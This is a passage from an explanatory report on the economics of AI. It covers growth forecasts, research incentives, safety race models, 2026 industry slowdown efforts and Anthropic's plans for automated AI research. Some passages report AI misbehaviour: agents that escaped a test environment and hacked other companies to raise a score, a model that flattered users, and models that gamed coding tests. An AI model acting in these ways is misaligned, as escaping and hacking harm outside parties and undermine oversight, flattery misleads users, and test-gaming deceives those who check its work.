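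Forecasts of economic effects have done better so far, at least those that predicted small effects. Todd, like most of the panel, expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. But the use of AI at work grew faster than most forecasters expected. They thought AI would help with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. High forecasts also missed sometimes. Todd's median forecast for the leading developers' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, about double what OpenAI and Anthropic were taking in by the autumn.

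This record is weaker evidence than the number of misses suggests. The forecasts were too low for the same reason, the speed of AI progress since 2024, so they are closer to one mistake than to six. If progress slowed, the same people's forecasts could all be too high. Todd also had a view to defend, because he had argued in 2025 that AI as capable as people might arrive by 2030, though he reports his own misses in detail.

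The GDP forecasts have hardly been tested yet. The economists' pooled forecast of average growth up to 2029 has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, while assuming rapid AI progress raises their median by only 0.8 points. Growth of 3.3% would therefore be consistent with rapid progress, or with slow progress and some good luck, though growth of 8% would be much harder to explain without AI.

Electrification took 40 years to spread and computers took 20, according to AI Frontiers. If AI spreads as fast as computers did, counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022, its effects would become large in the early 2040s, and weak growth up to 2030 would not rule that out. The computer boom of the late 1990s added about 0.65 percentage points a year to productivity growth. According to Karger and colleagues, the economists' forecasts imply that AI will add about half as much by 2030 and a similar amount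 by 2050.

### What a good record can't settle

Forecasters are often reliable on familiar questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions and contracts, which found that events generally happened about as often as forecasters had predicted. However, forecasts on some highly consequential subjects were systematically biased. The forecasts were also made hours to years ahead, whereas the survey's questions are about 2050.

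Nobody can check a method for forecasting transformative AI against past cases, because there aren't any. Economists who compare AI with electricity forecast small effects, and those who compare it with the industrial revolution forecast large ones. Both comparisons are weak, since factories with electric motors still needed workers and transformative AI might not. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) discusses a further difficulty, which is that a forecast of what will happen if something else happens first can't be checked unless that first thing happens. The survey's forecasts for rapid progress are conditional in this way, so if AI progress turns out to be moderate, nobody will know whether 3.5% was a good answer.

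Small errors in growth forecasts also compound over long periods. At 2.5% growth an economy doubles in 28 years, and at 3.5% it does so in 20. A one-point error is hardly noticeable after two or three years, but pension planners who rely on the forecast for decades will plan for an economy of the wrong size.

Growth depends on decisions that governments and investors haven't made yet. The economists thought a large federal programme to speed up AI would raise yearly growth by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points, about a third of the increase they expected from rapid AI progress itself. Clark used his forecast to argue for strict international rules, which might slow the growth he forecast. In the survey reported by Econbrowser, macroeconomists expected growth to continue but named a collapse in AI spending as the most likely cause of the next recession.

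A median forecast also leaves out most of what people fear. Someone who gives AI a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and otherwise expects growth of about 4%, still has a median forecast close to 4%. So does someone who expects the same growth and sees no danger. People can therefore agree about the median and want very different policies. They can also support the same policy despite very different forecasts. Acemoglu, whose estimate is among the lowest, joined more than 200 economists, executives and researchers in an open letter asking for guardrails before AI causes a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution", according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026).

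### Forecasters with a stake in the answer

Many of the best-known forecasts come from people who profit if others believe them. Kachwala and Mishra's collection of forecasts for Reuters includes $3 trillion to $4 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure by 2030, from the head of Nvidia, and a "digital labor" market of up to $12 trillion, from the head of Salesforce, which sells AI agents. 财联社's *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026) pointed out that Clark spoke while Anthropic was preparing to go public and its reported expected value was falling from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion.

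Company leaders have a stake in AI's success, but the record doesn't support discounting all of their forecasts. They predicted AI capabilities more accurately than disinterested superforecasters did, perhaps because they can see models that nobody else has used. They have no such advantage in predicting how quickly hospitals or insurers will change the way they work, which is the source of most of the uncertainty about GDP.

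A stake can also affect which result people hear about. Anthropic published all three of its scenarios, but speeches and headlines usually cite only one number, and $44 trillion got far more attention than $34.1 trillion. Researchers without products to sell can have interests too. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the survey, has worried about transformative AI for a decade, though the survey produced forecasts of modest growth.

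Spending forecasts are unusual because the people who make them can help them come true. If Nvidia's customers believe that the world will spend $4 trillion on infrastructure, each has a reason to order chips before its rivals do. Those orders then make the forecast look accurate, whether or not enough people will pay to use the computers.

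## How does expected profit steer what AI developers build?

Estimates of which markets will be valuable may steer AI research, much as spending forecasts encourage orders for chips. The theory of directed technical change holds that inventors work on what they expect to be profitable. In an early version from 1932, John Hicks argued that expensive labour encourages labour-saving inventions. Daron Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* (2002) adds the number of buyers to the theory. A machine that suits a common kind of worker sells more copies than one that suits a rare kind, even if the rare workers are more expensive.

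### Splitting 100 units of research

Suppose a firm has 100 units of research to divide between two products. The payoff from each is the size of its market times the square root of the effort, so four times the research only doubles the result. One market is twice as large as the other. If *x* units go to the larger market, the total payoff is

2√*x* + √(100 − *x*)

The firm does best when its last unit of research earns the same in both directions:

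1/√*x* = 1/(2√(100 − *x*)), so *x* = 4 × (100 − *x*) = 80

The larger market gets 80 units of research and the smaller one gets 20. A market twice the size therefore attracts four times as much research. The smaller market still gets some because the first few units devoted to it are very productive.

The best split yields a total payoff of 22.4, compared with 21.2 for an equal split and 20 if the firm ignores the smaller market. An equal split lowers the payoff by only about 5%, so a developer with aims other than profit could depart from the best split and give up little profit, at least if returns to research diminish this fast.

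A firm chooses what to research based on the profit it expects, which depends only partly on market size. Suppose one market is twice as large as another, but the firm expects to keep half as much of each dollar there, perhaps because rivals would copy the product sooner. The two markets would then be equally attractive, and the firm would split its research evenly between them.

### What happened when drug markets changed size

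The theory is hard to test because a good invention creates its own market. Many people buy statins today, but that doesn't show that a large market led to their discovery. Acemoglu and Joshua Linn got around this problem in *Market Size in Innovation* (2004) by using the ageing of the American baby boomers. It shrank the market for drugs that young people take relative to the market for drugs that middle-aged people take, and drug companies had not caused the change.

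Acemoglu and Linn studied the new drugs that US regulators approved between 1970 and 2000. They found that when the potential market for a category of drugs grew by 1%, about 4% more new non-generic drugs entered that category. For drugs with an active ingredient new to the United States, the increase was 4% to 6%. To estimate the potential market for each of 33 categories over time, they combined survey data on how much people of each age spent on it with the number and income of people of each age.

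Pierre Dubois and three co-authors found a much weaker response in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2015), which compares expected revenues across countries. They estimated that a 1% larger market leads to only 0.23% more drugs with new ingredients. The table shows how a firm would divide its 100 units if we changed the square root to match each estimate.

| Extra inventions when a market grows 1% | Research for the larger market | Research for the smaller market |
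|---|---|---|
| 4% (Acemoglu and Linn) | 97 | 3 |
| 1% (square root) | 80 | 20 |
| 0.23% (Dubois and co-authors) | 70 | 30 |

Both studies support the direction of the effect, but their estimates of its size differ too much for us to use either one for AI.

AI also differs from drugs in ways that probably weaken the effect. Research on a heart drug does little for acne, while a better general model helps programmers, lawyers and translators at once, so market size affects how much a developer spends on a model more than what kind of model it trains. Developers mostly choose a direction later, when they decide which tasks to train the model on and which products to build around it. Drug companies also have patents that last for years, while a lead in AI often lasts for months, so AI developers have more reason to favour markets that pay soon.

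### Replacing workers or assisting them

If a developer measures its market in wages, as Anthropic reportedly did to estimate a $30 trillion market, replacing workers looks far more profitable than assisting them. In the claims-processing example, a system that did the whole job could sell for up to ten times as much as a tool that made the worker 10% more productive. If the replacement market is ten times larger, a developer in the square-root model puts 99 of the 100 units into replacement.

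That exaggerates the difference, because the developer in the example kept only $15,000 a year, not the $100,000 wage. If the tool's maker kept $7,500, the ratio would be two to one and the split would be 80 to 20 again. Competition narrows the gap, but most of the research still goes to replacement.

Erik Brynjolfsson thinks this bias is harmful. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), named after Alan Turing's proposal to test machines by whether they can pass for people, he argues that AI built to imitate people makes their labour less valuable, while AI that does things people can't do leaves them indispensable. He calls imitation a trap because workers who lose income also lose the bargaining power and political influence they need to insist on a share of the gains or on a different kind of technology.

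Brynjolfsson also argues that imitation has a limited payoff. If an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job of the time, people would have had plenty of pottery and clothing but no vaccines or aeroplanes. A developer that measures its market by the wages paid for existing work will tend to underrate new products, because nobody is yet paid to make them.

Taxes add to the bias. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at more than 25%, but equipment and software at only about 5% after the 2017 tax reform. Suppose, as a simplification, that an employer pays these rates on top of the pre-tax cost. Work that takes $100 of labour then costs the employer $125, while a $115 machine that does the same work costs about $121. The employer would choose the machine, even though it uses more resources than the worker.

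Acemoglu and Simon Johnson are especially critical of what Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" automation, which displaces workers but hardly raises productivity. Self-checkout machines are a standard example. If the claims AI cost $98,000 a year to run instead of $5,000, a firm could still save money by replacing the worker. But the economy would gain at most $2,000, and the worker might lose $100,000. In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Johnson argue that new technology has raised ordinary wages mainly when it created new tasks for people and workers had enough power to claim a share of the gains. They don't think either happens automatically.

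Other economists, including Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in *Do We Want Less Automation?* (2023), reply that replacing some workers often helps others. London taxi drivers had spent years memorising the city's streets when satellite navigation automated that skill. This hurt those drivers but allowed many other people to earn money by driving. A developer deciding whether to build a navigation system couldn't have classed the system as either replacing workers or assisting them, because it did both.

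Automation can also increase demand for the workers who remain. According to the economist James Bessen, cash machines reduced the number of tellers in an average American urban bank branch from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Because branches became cheaper to run, banks increased the number of urban branches by 43%, so by these figures teller jobs fell by 7% rather than 35%. The average wage also rises in all of Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, although cognitive workers lose in the two faster ones.

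This reply is strongest when automation saves a lot of money and plenty of tasks still need people. Falling prices make AI less likely to be "so-so", which weakens Acemoglu and Johnson's objection. But as AI learns to do more of the remaining tasks, displaced workers have fewer jobs to move into, and Brynjolfsson's worry becomes more serious.

### How a large prize affects caution

Expected profit also affects how carefully developers work. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build a powerful AI, and each chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its caution, and the highest score wins. The winner's caution equals the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory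 at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". At *e* = 1, losing to a safe rival is as bad as a disaster.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, we can work out how cautious the winner will be:

1. The leader is ahead of the runner-up in capability by Δ and chooses caution *s*.
2. If the runner-up accepts defeat, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*).
3. To overtake, it must reduce its own caution to just under *s* − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff.
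4. Overtaking isn't worthwhile if *s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore chooses a level of caution equal to its lead divided by the enmity (Δ/*e*), or full caution if its lead is larger than the enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 70%. Either halving the enmity or doubling the lead reduces it to 40%.

More teams make it more likely that one is close behind the leader. The table gives the average chance of disaster when capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 4.

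| Number of teams | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 12% |
| 5 | 45% | 27% |
| 10 | 65% | 44% |

Armstrong and his co-authors also found that teams take more risk when they know more about each other's capabilities. This complicates the case for developers being more open, because an agreement to slow down depends on developers being able to check what the others are doing.

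A large prize is dangerous in this model when the losers get none of it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model to firms that promise to give away much of any enormous profit. This promise can reduce enmity between firms because a firm that loses the race still benefits from the winner's success.

### What later models change

In the original model, teams choose only how cautious to be. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) lets developers choose how fast to advance by deciding what share of their compute goes to research on more capable models. The model covers the period between AI that can automate the engineering of AI models and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe wipes out every developer's stake, whoever causes it. Each extra month of safety work reduces the danger, and each developer decides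 how large a reduction would justify a month's delay.

Developers that maximise their joint payoff accept a month's delay if it lowers the total hazard by 0.25%, which is their monthly discount rate. Three developers acting separately accept it only if it lowers the hazard by 8.3%. Each bears only a third of the hazard it adds, which raises the threshold to 0.75%. The remaining 7.5 percentage points come from the chance of winning the commercial prize by arriving earlier.

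| | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four developers race | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three developers race | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers race | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three developers, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three | 69 months | 6% |

These figures aren't estimates of the real danger. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set how much an early arrival matters so that racing developers would devote half their compute to research. Under the common rule they devote 0.06%, far less than anyone has seriously proposed. If the rule can delay arrival by no more than a year, the probability of catastrophe is still 47%.

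The model is more useful for showing which features of a prize cause racing. If the winner's prize and the value the losing firms keep both double, no developer speeds up, because each also has twice as much to lose in a catastrophe. If only the winner's prize doubles, the hazard reduction that developers demand rises from 8.3% to 10.8%, enough to push research to the highest level the model allows. A $30 trillion market is therefore less dangerous if several firms expect to share it. But a larger market may also attract more competitors, and adding a fourth developer has about the same effect as doubling the winner's prize alone.

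Other models differ on whether fear of a catastrophe slows developers down, because they make different assumptions about whether one developer's restraint reduces the total danger. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect whether developers race. If a developer believes that a rival will release an equally dangerous system anyway, it faces the same risk whether it races or waits, so only the prize affects its choice. In Gan's model, a developer that slows down reduces the total danger, because each developer's system adds a separate risk.

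The length of the race also affects whether developers gain by ignoring safety. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race over many rounds in which unsafe developers move faster but may suffer a setback. If the race is short, those who ignore safety tend to win. In a longer race, they are more likely to suffer a setback before the end. Under some conditions in longer races, though, society does better when developers take more risk, so a rule that always required caution could do harm.

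*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested similar choices on people. Participants in pairs repeatedly chose between safe development and faster, better-paid unsafe development, with a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Their willingness to take risks didn't fully explain their choices, which also depended on what their opponent did and on the fear of falling behind. But each player's risk affected only that player, so the experiment can't show how people behave when one player's failure would ruin both.

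Some critics think racing is a mistake even for a selfish player. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. It argues that people overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes the other side more likely to race.

### Attempts to slow down together in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies to improve their score on a test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which describes every company as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (reproduced in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).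 The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, but *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) points out that they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

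1. Each developer gives independent evaluators the same kind of access as its employees.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, admitting evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said his company would do the same (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). Neither company set a limit on its pace of development. Race models would predict this, since admitting evaluators barely reduces a developer's lead, while slowing down alone could lose it the prize.

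The second step may be illegal without the government's help, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work on safety. An American waiver also would not protect the companies in Europe, where they have nobody to ask for one, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

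Critics suspected that the companies were protecting themselves. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial racing is dangerous but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and boasting of its $30 trillion market. A slowdown that preserves everyone's position benefits the leader most. But this doesn't explain why companies that were behind also agreed, unless they hoped to catch up while the leader held back.

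Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a California federal court on September 18. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They allege that the public endorsements of September 12 amounted to an illegal agreement, and that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. The complaint also cites the July statement as an early sign of coordination (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, but they object to the companies doing so collectively, which they call a "shortcut".

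Gan's model helps explain why the case is difficult. The common rule that reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 6% sets the pace that maximises the developers' joint payoff, and antitrust law exists largely to stop competitors from maximising their joint profits. The calculation leaves out what customers lose by waiting for better AI, which is the harm the plaintiffs allege. It also leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone other than the developers. A court or regulator would have to weigh these two harms, and the developers' profits are a poor measure of either.

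President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. On September 29, the four companies in the lawsuit, along with Meta and Nvidia, signed a one-page White House accord that calls for four layers of controls and audits. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as industry self-regulation. The accord doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. Gan calculates that even if every developer raised the share of its compute it uses for safety from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall only to 54%, partly because developers would respond by racing faster.

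In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can also improve safety, because developers copy practices that attract good employees. But he now wants legislation that includes speed limits. The plaintiffs have said they don't object to companies asking Congress for rules. A law would also bind a developer that refused to join a voluntary agreement, though not one based abroad.

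## Do developers with different customers build different AI?

In the race models, developers differ only in speed. Real developers also have different customers, and if expected profit steers research, their AI models should differ too. Businesses supply most of Anthropic's revenue, advertisers supply nearly all of Meta's, and OpenAI grew on monthly subscriptions from the public. But these companies tend to release similar models within months of one another, which suggests that the technology develops in much the same way whoever pays for it.

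### Five businesses

| Developer | Who pays | Early AI product | What the business rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Businesses, about 80% of revenue | Claude, sold to companies by usage | Finished work, especially code |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT subscribers, and increasingly businesses | ChatGPT | Frequent use by the public |
| Google | Advertisers (about three quarters of revenue), then cloud customers | Models inside search and translation | Cheap answers on a huge scale |
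| Meta | Advertisers, nearly all revenue | Ranking of posts and adverts | Time spent in its apps |
| SpaceX | Starlink and rocket customers; AI was 17% of revenue in 2025 | Grok, inside the social network X | Computing capacity to use or rent out |

The financial data firm PitchBook (2026) estimated the 80% figure for Anthropic in mid-2026. Fried (2026), in *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO*, reports that the five largest of those businesses brought in about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of the year, or roughly $1.7 billion each on average. Losing one of them would cost Anthropic as much as losing nine million people who pay $20 a month. A ChatGPT subscriber who dislikes a model can only cancel, but a customer that large can also ask for changes and expect an answer.

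Google handles about 5 trillion searches a year, so adding a one-cent AI answer to every search would cost it $50 billion a year. That gives Google a strong reason to develop small, cheap models alongside its best ones. It also designs its own AI chips and rents computing capacity to other companies, including Anthropic. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Fried, so Google makes money when a customer picks Claude over its own Gemini.

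Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg set out a different aim in his essay *Personal Superintelligence* (2025). He wants everyone to have an assistant that helps with their own goals, and contrasts this with developers who want to automate all valuable work. This aim suits Meta's advertising business, because people who talk to an assistant every day spend more time where Meta can show them adverts. It was also cheaper for Meta to give some of its models away because it doesn't depend on selling access to them.

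SpaceX may end up earning more from other developers' models than from its own. Anthropic, a competitor, could end up paying SpaceX $3.1 billion a month in rent. That is about $37 billion a year, more than eleven times what SpaceX's whole AI division earned in 2025. But either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, so this income isn't yet secure.

### How customers' wishes get into a model

Developers train a model partly by rewarding answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. Customers therefore influence how the model behaves as well as the products around it. Two episodes from early 2025 show how this can go wrong.

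In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, and withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered people and agreed with bad ideas. OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and had relied too much on short-term feedback. People like hearing that they are right, so a model trained on their ratings will agree with them more often.

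Anthropic had a version of the same problem in coding. It acknowledged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, sometimes wrote code that handled only the cases in the tests, so it passed them but didn't work in general. A customer who checks an AI's work by running tests will be satisfied with code like this for a while.

These failures fit what each company was selling, but they weren't limited to one company. OpenAI's reasoning models also learned to game coding tests during training, because OpenAI was training on code too. The kind of feedback probably matters more than which company collects it, and a company's customers affect how much of each kind it collects.

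### From coding to automated research

OpenAI started earlier in coding. In 2021 its Codex model powered GitHub Copilot, which completes programmers' code as they type. In March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT became a hit, OpenAI closed outside developers' access to Codex and directed them to its general chat models. White, in *Activity tagged "Anthropic"*, quotes a writer who thinks OpenAI lost its lead because the company, a research lab until ChatGPT, spent the following years in internal conflict.

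Anthropic had no hit consumer product to distract it. Its Claude 3.5 Sonnet became a favourite of programmers in 2024, and in February 2025 it released Claude Code, an agent that reads a project, edits the files, runs the program and tries again when something fails. Coding suits agents unusually well. A computer can test code automatically, which makes a training signal easy to produce, and programmers are expensive enough that their employers will pay a lot for help. Anthropic also charges mostly by the amount of text processed, and an agent that works for hours processes far more than a chatbot answering a question.

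Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, reports that Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025, and that the amount it earned for each dollar spent on compute and infrastructure rose from about 40 cents in early 2025 to $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026. Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, attribute Anthropic's commercial lead to Claude Code's success with software developers and describe OpenAI as unfocused. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* credits an early focus on business customers, but warns that the lead could be fleeting.

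Much of this revenue growth seems to depend on coding. According to the prospectus, companies pay less than $75 a month on average for each employee who uses Claude Enterprise for other work (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). The heaviest spenders on Ramp were paying OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies about $7,200 per employee per month, or 96 times as much. Those are extreme cases, and an ordinary programmer costs far less, but office workers at $75 a month would not have produced this growth.

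Anthropic's own engineers use these tools too, so a product for customers also speeds up the research behind the next model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the company's history into stages:

1. Until 2023, people wrote the code themselves.
2. From 2023, they copied short pieces of code out of a chatbot.
3. From 2025, agents wrote and edited whole files.
4. Now agents run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents.
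5. At some future date, which Anthropic gives as "20XX?", agents might build and train models themselves.

Anthropic calls the last stage "closing the loop", also known as recursive self-improvement. Anthropic writes that it isn't inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. That doesn't mean research goes eight times faster, partly because extra code may be less useful and partly because research includes other work. Suppose coding took up a share *s* of researchers' time and is now eight times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. Research as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

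1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/8)

If coding took 30% of the time, research goes 1.36 times as fast. If it took 57%, research goes twice as fast. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the evaluator METR estimated roughly this acceleration at Anthropic. If coding took 57% of the time, even infinitely fast coding would make research only 2.3 times as fast. To go much faster, Anthropic has to automate the rest of the job, such as choosing experiments and judging the results. The formula doesn't establish whether coding really took 57% of the time, but it explains why a company that has automated most of its coding would turn to research next.

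### What the prospectus adds

Mowshowitz concludes from a close reading of the prospectus that closing the loop is Anthropic's core business plan. In his paraphrase, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. If each model helps to build the next one, whoever automates research first may get further and further ahead. A company with slower research could then see its products become obsolete within months, even if its customers are happy with them now.

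A company that believes this expects to gain little from coming second. In Armstrong et al.'s race model, that belief leads developers to take more risk. A rival that reads the prospectus also has reason to speed up.

The size of the market supports the same conclusion. Lorica reports that Anthropic cites a figure of more than $40 trillion for the value knowledge workers generate each year, a third of world output. Like the $30 trillion figure, this is an upper limit, not a forecast. But a company that considers all knowledge work its market will see programming as the first of many occupations, and faster research as the way to reach the others before its competitors do.

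When Anthropic amended the prospectus on November 2, it disclosed that it had previously failed to notice a large acceleration in its own development until after it happened, and might do so again, according to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026). It also expected it might soon reach the threshold for AI-driven acceleration in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it takes as its models improve. In a further amendment on November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" rather than on anything current models had done.

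Anthropic already devotes money and staff to automating its research, which neither routine caution nor publicity explains. Such warnings are still partly routine, and IT之家 points out that sceptics can dismiss talk of self-improving models as a way to promote the shares.

Anthropic also says it doesn't intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without effective human supervision, even if that becomes technically possible. It is considering a policy change to ensure that people always control the process. How much this restrains the company depends on what counts as effective supervision when agents do most of the work.

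Critics think the plan is reckless anyway. On November 18, the day Anthropic priced its shares, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published the statement *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). CA23 (2026) gives a more detailed criticism in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*. CA23 thinks Anthropic means to race to the most capable AI it can still control, then pause and use its lead to make the AI safe before going further. The weak point is the lead, which CA23 expects to be under a month, far short of the extra year or two Amodei argued for in September.

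CA23 also lists points in Anthropic's favour: its models misbehave less than OpenAI's in everyday ways, its commercial success gives it influence over policy, and it has probably pushed competitors to improve some of their safety practices. If the last point is right, Anthropic has affected the industry's direction, though in a way that makes developers more alike.

### Who can make Anthropic change course

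Most companies answer to their shareholders, who usually want profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and the company's stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over that balance, so the duty allows directors to put safety above profit but hardly forces them to.

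The voting rules matter more. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects a majority of the company's board. The seven co-founders hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on nearly everything else. Neither the trust's shares nor the founders' share brings in any money. Mowshowitz calculates that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he regards as a good governance body but not one focused on AI safety. In practice, the founders control Anthropic's direction as long as enough of them stay.

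Investors bought the shares regardless. Tsai (2026), in *Anthropic S-1*, quotes The Register's Carly Page, who wrote that Wall Street was "invited to bankroll Anthropic's AI ambitions, but not necessarily to call the shots". Axios had suggested that some investors would pay less for a company with a duty to humanity, but Ingram (2026), in *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down*, notes that the final price was $83, above the earlier range of $70 to $78. The trust may still have lowered the price, since nobody knows what investors would have paid without it, but not enough to keep the shares from selling above that range.

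Shareholders without votes can still put pressure on Anthropic by selling their shares. A lower share price would make it more expensive for the company to raise money and would reduce the value of its employees' shares, and both would push the founders towards whatever raises revenue soonest. Anthropic can ignore that pressure for now. Mowshowitz puts its cash and investments before the IPO at $131 billion, enough to pay for more than three years of compute at its third-quarter rate. But its long contracts will raise that bill, and Anthropic won't be able to keep ignoring shareholders if revenue disappoints.

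Anthropic's structure is also less unusual than it looks. Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta, as do Google's two founders together at Alphabet and Elon Musk at SpaceX. A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's board. Ordinary shareholders can't outvote the people in charge at any of the five companies, so a lack of shareholder control can't explain why the companies differ, but what the people in control want might.

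Those wishes have so far led Anthropic's leaders to give up a customer to restrict how people use Claude, but not to accept a similar sacrifice over how quickly they build the next model. In 2026, the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, a dispute that was still unresolved when Axios wrote about it in June. It also decided that year not to slow down unilaterally. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, any measure beyond admitting evaluators has to apply to the whole industry.

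### The case that they all end up in the same place

The timing of new methods is the best evidence that developers' customers have little effect on what they build. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, the first well-known reasoning model (a model that works through a problem at length before it answers). Google followed in December, the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025, and Anthropic and xAI (now part of SpaceX) in February. These companies had very different customers and owners, yet they all introduced reasoning models within about five months. Some must have been working on the idea before they saw o1.

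Coding agents arrived almost as close together. Anthropic previewed Claude Code in February 2025, OpenAI released its own command-line agent in April, and Google opened one called Jules to the public in May. If Anthropic had never existed, programmers would probably have waited a few months longer for a good agent, or perhaps a year if Anthropic's success persuaded the others to hurry.

Developers have many reasons to build similar AI. They all build on the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Researchers take their knowledge with them when they change employers, and the companies all run the same tests. Companies also learn directly from one another's models. Fried reports that 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its rules. Some outside experts believe that much of this was distillation, in which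 customers query Claude an immense number of times and train another model on its answers.

OpenAI had a much larger consumer business than Anthropic, but it also planned to automate research. In October 2025, Altman set goals of an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. Coding customers may have helped Anthropic get further with this plan, but they can't be the reason that both companies want it.

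Benchmark results are less clear. In June 2026 PitchBook reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, against 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. That was a wide gap in the field where Anthropic had specialised. By November, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were level on the Remote Labor Index, though Anthropic's more expensive Fable 5.2 scored twice as high. Any gap between the two developers therefore depends on which models we compare. The two tests also measure different things, so the results don't prove that OpenAI caught up.

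Meta was an exception in early 2025. Its Llama 4 models, released in April, didn't reason at length as the other developers' models did. Meta had few customers who would pay for code, so it may have had less reason to hurry. But Llama 4 also disappointed users in other ways, so the simpler explanation is that Meta had fallen behind.

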